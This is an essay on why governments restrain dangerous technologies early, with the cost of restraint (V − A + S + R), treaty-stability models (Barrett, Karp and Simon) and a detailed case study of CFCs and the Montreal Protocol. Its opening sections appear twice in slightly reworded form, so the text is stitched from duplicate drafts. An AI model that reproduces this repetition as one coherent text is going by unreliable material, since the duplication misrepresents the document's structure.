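# The cost of restraint and the availability of substitutes as conditions for early action on dangerous technologies

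## What makes restraint cheap or costly?

Technological restraint is a decision not to develop, deploy or use a technology, or to do so more slowly or within limits. Governments have practised it unevenly. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and dozens of other states signed a treaty against biological weapons, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production of CFCs, the refrigerants and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer. They have done far less about greenhouse gases, although an early paper on global warming appeared in 1896. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas collected many lesser-known cases of restraint. States began or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped plans for radiological "death dust".

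A common explanation for the pattern is that governments hold back when they lose little by doing so, either because a substitute is available or because the technology was never very useful. If this is right, the prospects for restraint on advanced AI look poor, since many people expect the technology to be very valuable.

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) compares the 1987 ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol, with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Both treaties dealt with long-lived gases emitted by many countries, with the United States a leading source. Yet the US Senate approved Montreal unanimously, while opposition to Kyoto was just as solid. Sunstein explains the difference mainly by American officials' belief that Montreal's benefits far exceeded its costs and that the reverse was true of Kyoto. The comparison cannot isolate the effect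 of cost, because the two problems also differed in how uncertain the science was and how unevenly the gains and losses fell. Testing the explanation also requires a definition of cost that applies to both refrigerants and weapons.

### The cost of restraint

A substitute is another way to get most of the same benefit with less of the danger. Early action means a binding limit that governments adopt before the feared harm has occurred on a large scale. The cost of restraint has four parts:

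cost of restraint = V − A + S + R

V is the value of the technology to whoever would use it, and A is the value of the best alternative that the limit still permits. S is the cost of switching and enforcement, such as new machinery and inspections. R is the market share or military strength the country loses to rivals who do not hold back. For a weapon, V − A is the marginal military value, or what the weapon adds to the forces a state already has. A government that weighs costs against benefits will hold back when the total cost of restraint is smaller than the harm it expects to avoid.

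An invented example shows how much depends on A. Farmers use a pesticide that is worth $100 million a year to them. Scientists see a 10% chance that it is poisoning the groundwater, which would do $300 million of damage a year, so the expected harm is $30 million a year. In one version, farmers can buy a harmless pesticide that works nearly as well. In the other, they would have to go back to weeding and crop rotation.

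| $ million a year | Close substitute | Poor substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the pesticide (V) | 100 | 100 |
| Value of the best permitted alternative (A) | 90 | 40 |
| Switching and enforcement (S) | 5 | 5 |
| Losses to foreign growers (R) | 3 | 3 |
| Cost of restraint | 18 | 68 |
| Expected harm avoided | 30 | 30 |
| Decision | Ban | No ban |

The danger is the same in both columns, but the decision is different. The example also suggests why the cost of restraint should matter for early action in particular. With the close substitute, a ban is worthwhile once the government believes the chance of poisoning is above 6%, but with the poor one, the threshold is about 23%. Evidence strong enough to support the higher figure takes longer to gather, and some of it may come only from wells that are already contaminated.

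### Four things that "cheap" can mean

The farmers bear the $18 million cost of the ban and the people who drink the water get the benefit, so the outcome may depend on which group the agriculture minister listens to. The same mismatch arises between countries. In Sunstein's account, the United States decided on both treaties by weighing domestic gains and losses, with little regard for gains to the rest of the world. Compensating the losers can sometimes solve the problem. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), gives the example of the North Pacific fur seal, which hunting at sea had brought close to extinction by 1911. Stopping the hunting was good for the four countries involved as a group but bad for Canada and Japan, whose sealers did it. Under a treaty signed that year, the United States and Russia, where the seals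 bred, gave Canada and Japan a share of their own harvest.

Whether a country gains from restraint can also depend on whether others join. The term R captures part of this dependence. The rest comes from the benefits, since one country's restraint may barely reduce a danger that many countries create. On Sunstein's reading of the figures, the United States would have gained from meeting its obligations under the Montreal Protocol even if no other country had done so. Some influential analyses found that it would have lost under the Kyoto Protocol even if every party complied. The prisoner's dilemma lies between these extremes. Each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if all had cooperated.

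Governments can act only on what they believe restraint will cost, which may differ from its actual cost. During the Clinton administration, some studies put the cost of Kyoto low, but they failed to persuade even much of the executive branch, and Sunstein's explanation rests on the costs that officials perceived. Mistaken beliefs can last a very long time. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly thought Parliament had outlawed them. In a Verfassungsblog essay, Maas also warns of an error in the other direction, in which a state gives up a promising technology and later observers tend to assume that it could never have worked. Finding out whether restraint looked cheap therefore requires going to the estimates that officials had when they decided.

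Finally, the cost of restraint can change over time. In *National Self-interest*, the political scientists Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002) point out that technical progress often makes pollution cheaper to cut, and that governments which once resisted strict rules may then accept them. If the harmless pesticide will reach the market in ten years, a ban today costs $68 million a year, while a ban delayed by ten years costs $18 million a year once it takes effect. But the delay leaves the groundwater at risk for ten more years.

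### Why widely signed treaties tend to ask little

For dangers that cross borders, as many do, the second of these distinctions, alone or only with others, matters most. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) modelled how many states will join a treaty that no outside power can enforce. Each government in the model first decides whether to join. The members then jointly set their pollution cuts to maximise their combined benefit, while each outsider cuts only as far as its own benefit justifies. A treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

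An FAO account of the model gives an example with ten identical countries. When any country cuts pollution by one unit, every country gains 10, and cutting q units costs a country 0.125 × q². With no treaty, each country cuts 40 units and gets a payoff of 3,800. If all ten cooperated, each would cut 400 units and get 20,000. But no treaty with more than three members is stable.

A treaty of four is unstable because a member gains by leaving. Each member cuts 160 units and gets 5,600. If one leaves, it goes back to cutting 40 units, and the other three, who now have one fewer partner to take into account, reduce their cuts to 120 each. World abatement falls by 240 units, so the leaver loses 2,400 in environmental benefit but saves 3,000 in abatement costs, for a net gain of 600. Economists call this free riding. The temptation is far greater in a treaty of ten, where a country that left would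 get 32,600 instead of 20,000. The stable treaty of three achieves only about 12% of the gains from full cooperation, and with these cost and benefit curves its size stays at three however many countries there are. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reports that models in this tradition typically give two or three members unless something extra, such as payments or penalties, holds a larger group together.

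*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) explains why a large group of countries can't hold a treaty together by threatening to end it if anyone leaves. Carrying out the threat would hurt the remaining members too, and the more of them there are, the more they would lose together, so they would rather renegotiate. Suppose that cooperating costs a country c, and that each cooperating country brings a benefit of d to every country, including itself. In the paper's model, full cooperation among N countries can last only if N is no greater than 1 + c/d. With c = 149 and d = 1, a treaty of 150 countries can last, but each country's net gain is only 1. With c = 4 and d = 3, no more than two countries can sustain full cooperation, although 150 countries would each gain a net 446 if they all cooperated.

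In the model, broad treaties add only a small gain to what governments would have done without them. They can still require a lot, as the cost of 149 shows, so the usual summary that they require little needs some care. The gain can be small because the costs cancel nearly all the benefits, or because the benefits exceed the costs by so much that governments would choose restraint anyway. Barrett puts the ozone treaty in the second group, at least for the industrial countries.

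Lowering the cost of restraint can reduce the number of countries in a stable treaty. *Participation Games and international environmental agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) describes a case in which each country can cut at most one unit of pollution, and each unit cut is worth 1 to every country. If a unit costs 3.5 to cut, a treaty of four is stable. Each member knows that if it left, the other three would stop cutting, because they would each get only 3 for their 3.5. If the cost falls to 1.5, the stable treaty shrinks to two, because the remaining members of a larger one would keep cutting after a country left. The problem disappears only when the cost falls below 1, and each country then cuts on its own. *A proposal for the reform of the Kyoto Protocol* (Karp and Zhao, 2006) notes that emissions trading might have driven members away by making membership cheaper.

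Karp and Zhao think the standard model describes real treaties poorly, since these can prescribe definite actions and allow exceptions for a fee. Karp and Simon trace the pessimistic result to an assumption about marginal cost, the cost of cutting one more unit. In earlier models, it rose at a steady or increasing rate. Marginal cost usually does not rise this way when a country can switch from one technology to another, and for some cost curves a treaty of any size can be stable even when the potential gains are large. For restraint in general, I would put the most weight on whether a substitute makes holding back worthwhile for each country alone. Such a substitute removes the free-rider problem, while one that only lowers the cost has no reliable effect on how many countries join.

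## What makes restraint cheap or costly?

Technological restraint is a decision not to develop, deploy or use a technology, or to do so more slowly or within limits. Governments have practised it unevenly. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and dozens of other states signed a treaty against biological weapons, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production of CFCs, the refrigerants and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer. They have done far less about greenhouse gases, although an early paper on global warming appeared in 1896. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, collected many lesser-known cases in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). States began or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped plans for radiological "death dust".

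A common explanation for the pattern is that governments hold back when they lose little by doing so, either because a substitute is available or because the technology was never very useful. If so, restraint on advanced AI looks unlikely, since many people expect the technology to be very valuable.

*Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), compares the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone depletion with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Both problems involve long-lived gases from many countries, with the United States a leading source. Yet the US Senate approved Montreal unanimously and was just as united against Kyoto. Sunstein attributes the difference mainly to American officials' belief that Montreal's benefits far exceeded its costs and that the reverse was true of Kyoto. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of cost, because the two problems also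 differed in how uncertain the science was and in how unevenly the gains and losses fell. Testing the effect of cost more widely requires a definition that applies to both refrigerants and weapons.

### The cost of restraint

A substitute is another way to get most of the same benefit with less of the danger. Early action means a binding limit that governments adopt before the feared harm has occurred on a large scale. The cost of restraint has four parts:

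cost of restraint = V − A + S + R

V is the value of the technology to whoever would use it, and A is the value of the best alternative that the limit still permits. S covers the costs of switching and enforcing, such as new machinery and inspections. R is the market share or military strength a country loses to rivals who do not hold back. For a weapon, V − A is the marginal military value, which is what the weapon adds to the forces a state already has. A government that weighs costs against benefits will hold back when the total cost of restraint is smaller than the harm it expects to avoid.

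An invented example shows how much the cost of restraint depends on whether a substitute is available. Farmers in some country use a pesticide worth $100 million a year to them. Scientists see a 10% chance that it is poisoning the groundwater, which would do $300 million of damage a year, so the expected harm is $30 million a year. In one version, a harmless pesticide that works nearly as well is on sale. In the other, farmers would have to go back to weeding and crop rotation.

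| $ million a year | Close substitute | Poor substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the pesticide (V) | 100 | 100 |
| Value of the best permitted alternative (A) | 90 | 40 |
| Switching and enforcement (S) | 5 | 5 |
| Losses to foreign growers (R) | 3 | 3 |
| Cost of restraint | 18 | 68 |
| Expected harm avoided | 30 | 30 |
| Decision | Ban | No ban |

The danger is the same in both columns, but the decision is different. The example also suggests why the cost of restraint should matter especially for early action. With the close substitute, a ban is worthwhile once the chance of poisoning passes 6%, but with the poor one, the government needs to believe the chance is about 23%. Stronger evidence takes longer to gather, and some of it may come only from wells that have already been poisoned.

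### Four things that "cheap" can mean

The farmers bear the $18 million cost of the ban and the people who drink the water get the benefit, so the outcome may depend on which group the agriculture minister listens to. Costs and benefits can also fall on different countries. In Sunstein's account, the United States decided on both treaties by weighing its own costs and benefits, and gave little weight to gains to the rest of the world. Countries that gain from a ban can sometimes compensate those that lose. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) gives an example in *International environmental agreements reconsidered*. By the early twentieth century, hunting at sea had brought the North Pacific fur seal close to extinction. A ban on hunting at sea would benefit the four countries involved as a group, but Canada and Japan, whose sealers did the hunting, stood to lose. Under a treaty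 of 1911, the United States and Russia, where the seals bred, gave the other two a share of their own harvest.

Whether restraint is cheap for a country can also depend on whether others join. The term R captures part of this. The rest comes from the benefits, since one country's restraint may barely reduce a danger that many countries create. On Sunstein's reading of the figures, the United States would have gained by meeting its Montreal obligations even if no other country had met its own. Some influential analyses found that it would have lost under Kyoto even if every party had complied. In a prisoner's dilemma, which lies between these extremes, each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if all had cooperated.

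Governments can act only on what they believe restraint will cost, which may differ from its actual cost. During the Clinton administration, some studies put the cost of Kyoto low, but they failed to persuade even much of the executive branch, and Sunstein bases his explanation on the costs that officials perceived. Mistaken beliefs can last a long time, as when English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they thought Parliament had outlawed them. Maas warns in a Verfassungsblog essay that when a state gives up a promising technology, later observers tend to assume it could never have worked. Judging whether restraint looked cheap therefore requires the estimates that officials had when they decided.

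Finally, the cost of restraint changes over time. In *National Self-interest*, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002) point out that technical progress often makes pollution cheaper to cut, and that governments which once resisted strict rules may then accept them. If the harmless pesticide will reach the market in ten years, a ban today costs $68 million a year until then, while a ban delayed by ten years costs $18 million a year once it takes effect. But the delay leaves the groundwater at risk for ten more years.

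### Why widely signed treaties tend to ask little

When a danger crosses borders, a government's choice depends heavily on what other governments do. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett modelled how many states will join a treaty that no outside power can enforce. In the model, members set their pollution cuts jointly to maximise their combined benefit, while each outsider cuts only as far as its own benefit justifies. A treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

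An FAO account of the model works through a case with ten identical countries. Each unit of pollution that any country cuts gives every country a benefit of 10, and cutting q units costs a country 0.125 × q². With no treaty, each country cuts 40 units and gets a payoff of 3,800. If all ten cooperated, each would cut 400 units and get 20,000. But no treaty with more than three members is stable.

The reason is easiest to see in a treaty with four members, where each cuts 160 units and gets a net benefit of 5,600. If one leaves, it goes back to cutting 40 units, and the other three reduce their cuts to 120 each because they have one fewer partner to take into account. World abatement falls by 240 units, so the leaver loses 2,400 in environmental benefit, but it saves 3,000 in abatement costs and gains 600 overall. Economists call this free riding. The temptation is far greater in a treaty of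 ten, where a country that left would get 32,600 instead of 20,000.

The stable treaty of three achieves only about 12% of the gains from full cooperation, and with these cost and benefit curves it stays at three members however many countries are added. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, report that the founding models in this tradition typically predicted treaties of two or three members unless something such as payments or penalties held a larger group together.

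*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) explains why a large group of countries can't hold a treaty together by threatening to abandon it if any member leaves. Abandoning the treaty would hurt the remaining members too, and the more of them there are, the more they would lose together, so they would rather renegotiate. In the paper's model, cooperating costs a country c, and each cooperating country brings a benefit of d to every country, including itself. Full cooperation among N countries can last only if N is no greater than 1 + c/d. With c = 149 and d = 1, a treaty of 150 countries survives, but each gains only 1 after subtracting its costs. With c = 4 and d = 3, no more than two countries can sustain full cooperation, although 150 cooperating countries would each gain 446.

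Broad treaties can require costly restraint, as the cost of 149 shows, so the usual summary that they require little needs some qualification. In the model, they add only a small gain to what governments would have achieved without them. This can happen because the costs of restraint nearly equal its benefits, or because restraint costs so little relative to its benefits that governments would choose it anyway. Barrett places the ozone treaty in the second category, at least for the industrial countries.

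Lowering the cost of restraint can reduce the number of countries in a stable treaty. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, describe a case in which each country can cut at most one unit of pollution, and each unit cut is worth 1 to every country. If a unit costs 3.5 to cut, a treaty of four is stable. If one member left, the other three would each get only 3 for their 3.5 and would stop cutting, so every member knows that the treaty depends on its staying. If the cost falls to 1.5, the stable treaty shrinks to two, because in a larger one the others would keep cutting after one left. The problem disappears only when the cost drops below 1, and each country then cuts on its own. Karp and Zhao (2006), in *A proposal for the reform of the Kyoto Protocol*, noted that reforms that make membership cheaper, such as emissions trading, might therefore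 drive members away.

Karp, Zhao and Simon doubt that real treaties work this way. Karp and Zhao call the standard model implausible, and show that a treaty with an escape clause, which lets a member pay a fine instead of cutting, can be cheaper and attract more members. Karp and Simon attribute the pessimism of earlier models to the assumption that marginal cost, the cost of cutting one more unit, rises at a steady or increasing rate. This is typically not true where a country can choose among several technologies, and for some cost curves a treaty of any size can be stable even when there is much to gain. The threshold holds despite these objections. A substitute that makes holding back worthwhile for each country alone removes the free-rider problem, while one that only lowers the cost may or may not bring more countries in.

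Evidence from real treaties partly supports the theory. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) compares ratifications across more than 200 global environmental treaties. Treaties with specific obligations attracted fewer countries, much as Barrett's work would suggest. Monitoring and enforcement made no significant difference to participation, and offers of financial or technical help brought more countries in. The sample leaves out problems on which governments never wrote a treaty, and these may include the hardest ones. A modest treaty may also gain members over time, as a small group can in the model of *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* (2022), where members cooperate only partly.

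### Three versions of the claim

The strongest version of the claim about cost is that governments adopt early limits only when the cost of restraint is low. A single well-documented exception would refute it, provided the officials involved knew the cost was high.

A more cautious claim is that low cost makes early action more likely. Testing it requires comparing several cases, including ones where restraint cost little and governments still did nothing. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta sorted countries by how much a problem would hurt them and how much cutting pollution would cost them. They expected vulnerable countries with low costs to be "pushers" for strict rules. Countries largely behaved as predicted on ozone, but only the pushers did on acid rain. When another researcher applied the scheme to climate policy, it fit 11 of 24 countries. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta also argue that cost alone is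 not a sufficient explanation, since a country that expects no damage has little reason to accept any cost.

The last version reverses cause and effect, so that acting lowers the cost of restraint. A rule or a price change can make it worthwhile to invent a substitute, which economists call induced innovation, and restraint that looked expensive at the time of the decision may turn out to be cheap ten years later. The test is whether the substitute was on sale before the rule, and at what price. Anyone who measures the cost only afterwards is liable to find that restraint was cheap in every success and to mistake the low cost for the cause.

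## Was giving up CFCs cheap, and did substitutes already exist?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They came into commercial use in 1928 as refrigerator coolants, replacing chemicals that were poisonous or flammable. CFCs are neither, and they were cheap to make, so other industries began using them to propel sprays, blow foam and clean microchips.

CFCs are also so stable that they survive long enough to reach the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees their chlorine, and each chlorine atom can destroy up to 100,000 ozone molecules, according to the National Academies. The chemists Molina and Rowland described the danger in 1974. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and probably harms crops and fisheries.

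The Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries signed in September 1987, froze CFC use at 1986 levels from 1989 and required cuts of 20% from 1993 and 50% from 1998. This counts as early action here because scientists had found the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 but did not establish that CFCs caused it until March 1988. Within a decade of the treaty, production and consumption had fallen by more than 80%.

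There are two common accounts of this success. Sunstein writes that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, thought the treaty itself had pushed industry in directions that seemed impossible two years earlier. Both accounts have some support, because CFCs were far easier to replace in some uses than in others.

### Spray cans and everything else

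CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans because a pump spray or a roll-on deodorant does the same job without propellant. In 1977 the US Congress passed a ban on CFCs in aerosols, to take effect by 1978, and Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries adopted their own bans. Firms such as DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, took them out of their own sprays to protect their public image. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, describes these as zero-cost moves that needed little research.

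In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to freeze the remaining uses, but industry blocked the plan. World production had dipped after the aerosol bans but began to climb again as manufacturers found new applications, according to the White House's *Environmental Quality* report.

Comparing aerosols with refrigerators shows the effect of cheap substitutes more clearly than comparing the ozone and climate treaties does, because the chemical, the danger and the government were all the same. The government banned CFCs in aerosols, where a cheap substitute existed, within four years of the first warning, but left refrigeration and other uses without one unregulated for another decade. The comparison is still imperfect, because concern about ozone was fading by the early 1980s and an administration hostile to regulation took office in 1981.

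CFCs were harder to replace in the other uses, which depended on their physical properties. A coolant has to vaporise at the right low temperature, and a replacement that behaves differently may require new equipment. Chemists therefore looked for molecules built like CFCs but with less chlorine. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12 with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. Chemists had known about many such compounds for decades, and the first patents on them go back to the 1930s. But in most cases nobody had worked out how to make them cheaply in bulk, whether long-term exposure to them was toxic, or how existing machines would need to change.

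| Use | Replacement in view around 1987 | How ready it was |
|---|---|---|
| Aerosols | Pump sprays, roll-ons | Available since the 1970s at almost no extra cost |
| Foams | HCFC-22, HCFC-141b | HCFC-22 already in production, HCFC-141b flammable and still under study |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | HFC-134a, HCFC-123 | Promising properties but no commercial experience |
| Solvents | Recovery and recycling, later new chemicals | Savings possible at once, replacement chemicals not yet in production |

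Even for foams, there were few substitutes to choose from. According to an article in a trial transcript on the website McSpotlight (1994), some of the compounds in DuPont's first review proved too toxic, others had no manufacturing process, and the expected cost was up to three times that of CFC-11. In March 1988, six months after the treaty, company officials told the Los Angeles Times that alternatives for the key uses, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away.

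### Why research on substitutes stopped

Some manufacturers began looking for substitutes in the late 1970s but gave up around 1981, because they estimated that the new compounds would cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation. *Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace, also links the end of DuPont's research to the arrival of the Reagan administration, which removed the political pressure. These explanations fit together, since a more expensive chemical has no market while the cheap one remains legal. Patents show how little work went on. Before 1987, HFC-134a, later one of the most promising coolants, appeared in about one US patent a year across all firms.

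A substitute can be cheap for society even if a firm that switched to it alone could not sell it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a $500 refrigerator contains $1 worth of CFC. A coolant that costs five times as much would add $4, or less than 1%, to the refrigerator's cost. Yet any coolant maker that switched alone would lose its customers to rivals who still sold CFCs. A rule that binds every producer removes this problem, although manufacturers still have to pay for research and new equipment.

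DuPont made about half of all American CFCs in 1986, but they brought in only 2.2% of its revenue, so it had less at stake than its market position suggests. Even so, the firm resisted further limits for years. In a 1986 position statement, DuPont explained that it had wanted regulators to wait for the results of scientific research. It pointed out that measurements showed no persistent change in total ozone over 20 years, and that computer models predicted no significant change for several decades. A 1981 Cato Institute article reports that the chemical industry wanted governments to do nothing until someone had measured significant depletion, an even stricter standard that would rule out early action almost by definition.

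The large producers later changed sides. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, credits the chemical industry, which had first opposed binding rules, with helping to make the treaty a success. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

### What officials expected to pay

The White House had estimates of costs and benefits four months before the signing. In *Ozone Background Paper*, a memo from the Council of Economic Advisers, Moore (1987) started from the EPA's forecast that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent 992,900 deaths from skin cancer among Americans then alive and those born up to 2075. Moore valued the lives saved at about $1.3 trillion, or roughly $1.3 million each after discounting.

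Industry expected a freeze to cost the United States about $1 billion in total by 2000, and the EPA's estimates for a reduction went up to about $4 billion. Moore concluded that the full discounted cost of the freeze and the 20% cut would be no more than $13 billion, about a hundredth of the benefit, though the memo gives no discount rate. The further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives, worth $106 billion. Moore thought this step was justified too, but by a much smaller margin, and noted that governments would review the evidence again before taking it. Five days after the memo, a paper for the Domestic Policy Council (1987) described the costs of inaction as "potentially enormous".

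In August 1988, after the treaty was signed but before it took effect, the EPA published a fuller analysis. This *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) counts costs up to 2075 and health benefits for Americans born before then, discounted at 2% a year. The agency expected that, without controls, the world would lose half its ozone layer by 2075 and 3.7 million Americans would die of skin cancer as a result. Limits like those in the treaty would prevent all but about 90,000 of these deaths and cost between $21 billion and $40 billion, depending on how quickly industry adapted.

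The discount rate matters a lot because the benefits are so far in the future. A dollar of benefit 80 years away is worth about 20 cents today at a 2% rate and about one cent at 6%. The EPA therefore repeated the calculation with a 6% rate and a lower value for each life saved.

| Treaty limits compared with no controls | EPA's main assumptions | Assumptions less favourable to regulation |
|---|---|---|
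| Discount rate | 2% | 6% |
| Value of preventing one death | $3 million | $2 million |
| Benefit from deaths prevented | $3,440 billion | $36 billion |
| Cost, if industry adapts quickly | $21 billion | $5 billion |
| Benefit per dollar of cost | about $160 | about $7 |

The treaty's benefits exceed its costs under both sets of assumptions. Under the less favourable set, however, cutting CFCs by 80% instead of 50% would cost about $3 billion more and bring only about $1 billion more in benefits. The calculations gave officials strong reasons to cut CFC use by half, but weaker reasons to go much further.

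*Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (DeCanio, 2003) reports that officials recognised before the treaty that they had to make an ethical choice about how much weight to give future generations. Once they chose to treat generations neutrally, according to DeCanio, any reasonable comparison overwhelmingly favoured regulation.

The EPA also estimated that if the United States acted alone, the benefits to Americans would fall to about $1.4 trillion. That was still at least 34 times the cost, so the country had no reason to free ride.

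These cost estimates assumed that much of the early reduction would come from conservation, such as recovering coolant when mechanics serviced car air conditioners and wasting less solvent. They did not assume that substitutes for every use would soon be on sale. Under the EPA's optimistic assumptions about conservation, a delay in the new chemicals made little difference, because they usually cost more than conserving did. But if industry was slow to conserve, a two-year delay would make the 20% cut hard to achieve and would transfer more than $10 billion extra from consumers to other parts of the economy. The agency did not count this transfer as a cost to society. It also left out temporary layoffs, administration, and any unknown hazards of the replacement chemicals.

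### Were the estimates right?

Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, compared forecasts of the marginal cost of limiting CFCs in the United States with estimates based on the prices buyers eventually paid. Forecasts from May 1986, before the Montreal Protocol, were much too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12, the compounds most common in foams and cooling, and slightly too low for CFC-113, a solvent. Forecasts from August 1988, the month of the EPA's final analysis, appear to have been too low.

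Hammitt's results do not support the simple story that officials feared a high cost and innovation then proved them wrong. The EPA's total cost estimate may well have been too low, since it dates from the period when forecasters were underestimating costs. But under the EPA's main assumptions, the treaty would have been worthwhile unless the true cost was nearly 90 times the agency's higher estimate.

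Opponents of the later phase-out expected far higher costs. *The High Cost Of Cool*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, forecast that it would cost $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years for American refrigeration and air conditioning alone. That estimate assumed CFC production would end completely by 1996, which is much harder than halving CFC use by 1998, so the gap between the two forecasts does not show that either was wrong.

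Experience with other regulations suggests some caution about cost forecasts, which can be too high or too low. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, examined 25 environmental and workplace rules and found that forecasters overestimated the total cost of 12 and underestimated that of 6. Often the cost was lower than forecast because the rule cut pollution less than planned, in which case the benefits were probably lower too. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011) adds that such a record does not necessarily show that the forecasts were biased.

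### Did the treaty lead to the inventions?

If firms already had substitutes, the treaty should have had little effect on research. Dugoua tested this by tracking 14 molecules that experts regarded as the best candidates to replace CFCs. Twelve came from a December 1988 study of their environmental effects, and two from histories of the treaty. Dugoua searched the text of 2.6 million US patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for every name of each molecule, and dated the patents by their application dates.

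A rise after 1987 could reflect a boom in chemical research, so Dugoua needed a comparison group. She chose hazardous air pollutants, a legal category that includes benzene and formaldehyde. Industry uses these chemicals in many of the same ways, but they have nothing to do with ozone. Dugoua selected the 28 whose patent or article counts had followed the most similar trend before 1987. She also used a computer model to sort the documents by subject, so that she could adjust for differences in how industry used the two groups.

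Before the treaty, the average substitute appeared in 5.4 patents a year. From 1988 to 1992 it appeared in about 21 more a year than expected from the comparison group, an increase of roughly 400%. The increase for articles was more than 500%. Dugoua (2021), an earlier version of the paper, reported the same rounded figures. The effect was statistically significant from 1989 for patents and from 1990 for articles, about the delay one would expect if research began after the signing.

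These percentages are probably too high, because 40% of the patents that mention a substitute mention more than one and so are counted more than once. Dugoua's second method avoids this problem by treating all 14 molecules as one. It compares them with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other chemicals chosen to match the substitutes' record before the treaty. By this method, patents rose by about 135% and articles by about 180%, so both still more than doubled. These smaller figures are safer to quote.

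Firms are unlikely to have finished the inventions earlier and kept them secret until regulation gave them a market. Several companies were working on the same molecules, so once the treaty was signed, each had a strong reason to patent whatever it had before a competitor did. If they had been hiding inventions, patent applications should have jumped in the following months. Dugoua found that applications rose gradually instead, including at DuPont and Allied, the two firms with the most patents. Secrecy would also have been difficult because a producer had to test a new solvent or coolant with its customers.

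The test leaves open the possibility that some firms had a head start. DuPont and Allied probably did, since in the weeks after the signing they applied for several patents that later inventors cited heavily. Firms that had worked on the molecules before 1987 made up only 13% of the companies involved but filed 57% of the later patents. Know-how that could not be patented would not appear in the data.

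The treaty's effect is also hard to separate from the effects of other events around the same time. Dugoua's estimates include the effects of national laws and of the stricter amendments that governments agreed in 1990 and 1992. They also cover the period in which scientists blamed CFCs for the ozone hole. To test whether consumer concern caused the increase in patents, Dugoua looked at six molecules used only in industrial processes that the public never sees. Patents rose sharply for almost all of them, so consumer pressure is an unlikely explanation. But the new science might have led firms to expect regulation even without a treaty, and a comparison with benzene cannot rule this out.

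### The case that known candidates made the treaty possible

Sunstein's account fits the patent evidence if it is modified. Industry did not have finished products in 1987, but chemists knew which family of molecules to search, and companies had reason to expect success. The treaty's targets reflected what industry thought it could manage. Negotiators failed to get a complete ban, which manufacturers lobbied against, and settled for a 50% cut that left more than ten years to develop replacements. On this reading, governments agreed to something they already expected to be affordable, as Barrett's model would predict.

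Dugoua accepts much of this. On her reading, the first treaty was modest and was expected to cost little, though no one had yet done the necessary research. The treaty then made CFCs a declining business, which gave firms a reason to do that research. As the expected cost of going further fell, governments agreed to a complete ban in the amendments of 1990 and 1992. The innovation that the treaty encouraged can explain the later ban, but it came too late to explain the original agreement.

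The existence of candidate substitutes cannot explain the timing of the 1987 agreement, because most of the same molecules were already known when manufacturers abandoned their research in 1981. Between those years, scientists discovered the ozone hole, the EPA produced its forecasts of skin cancer, and the politics shifted. The talks could have failed even with the same candidates available. In his account of the negotiations, Benedick stresses luck. President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancers removed, unexpectedly overruled opponents within the administration. In Europe, Britain's presidency of the European Community ended, and West Germany, Denmark and Belgium, which favoured strict limits, took over the negotiations.

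### Which countries wanted strict limits?

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta provide another test of how much cost matters, using a scheme that sorts countries by cost and vulnerability. *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (1994) first applied the scheme to the ozone negotiations and to a European agreement to cut sulphur emissions, which cause acid rain, by at least 30%. It measured cost relative to the size of each country's economy.

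| | Little damage expected | Severe damage expected |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost of cutting** | Bystander | Pusher |
| **High cost of cutting** | Dragger | Intermediate |

The scheme largely worked for ozone, but two of the most important countries did not fit it well. Under it, West Germany was a dragger and the United States an intermediate, yet both supported large reductions by the end of the negotiations. Falling costs may explain part of West Germany's later conduct. Its government announced in 1990 that it would phase out CFCs by 1995, having concluded that alternatives were close to commercially feasible for nearly all uses. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found more generally that countries accepted stricter ozone rules as costs fell, and that some favoured such rules because they hoped to sell the replacement technology.

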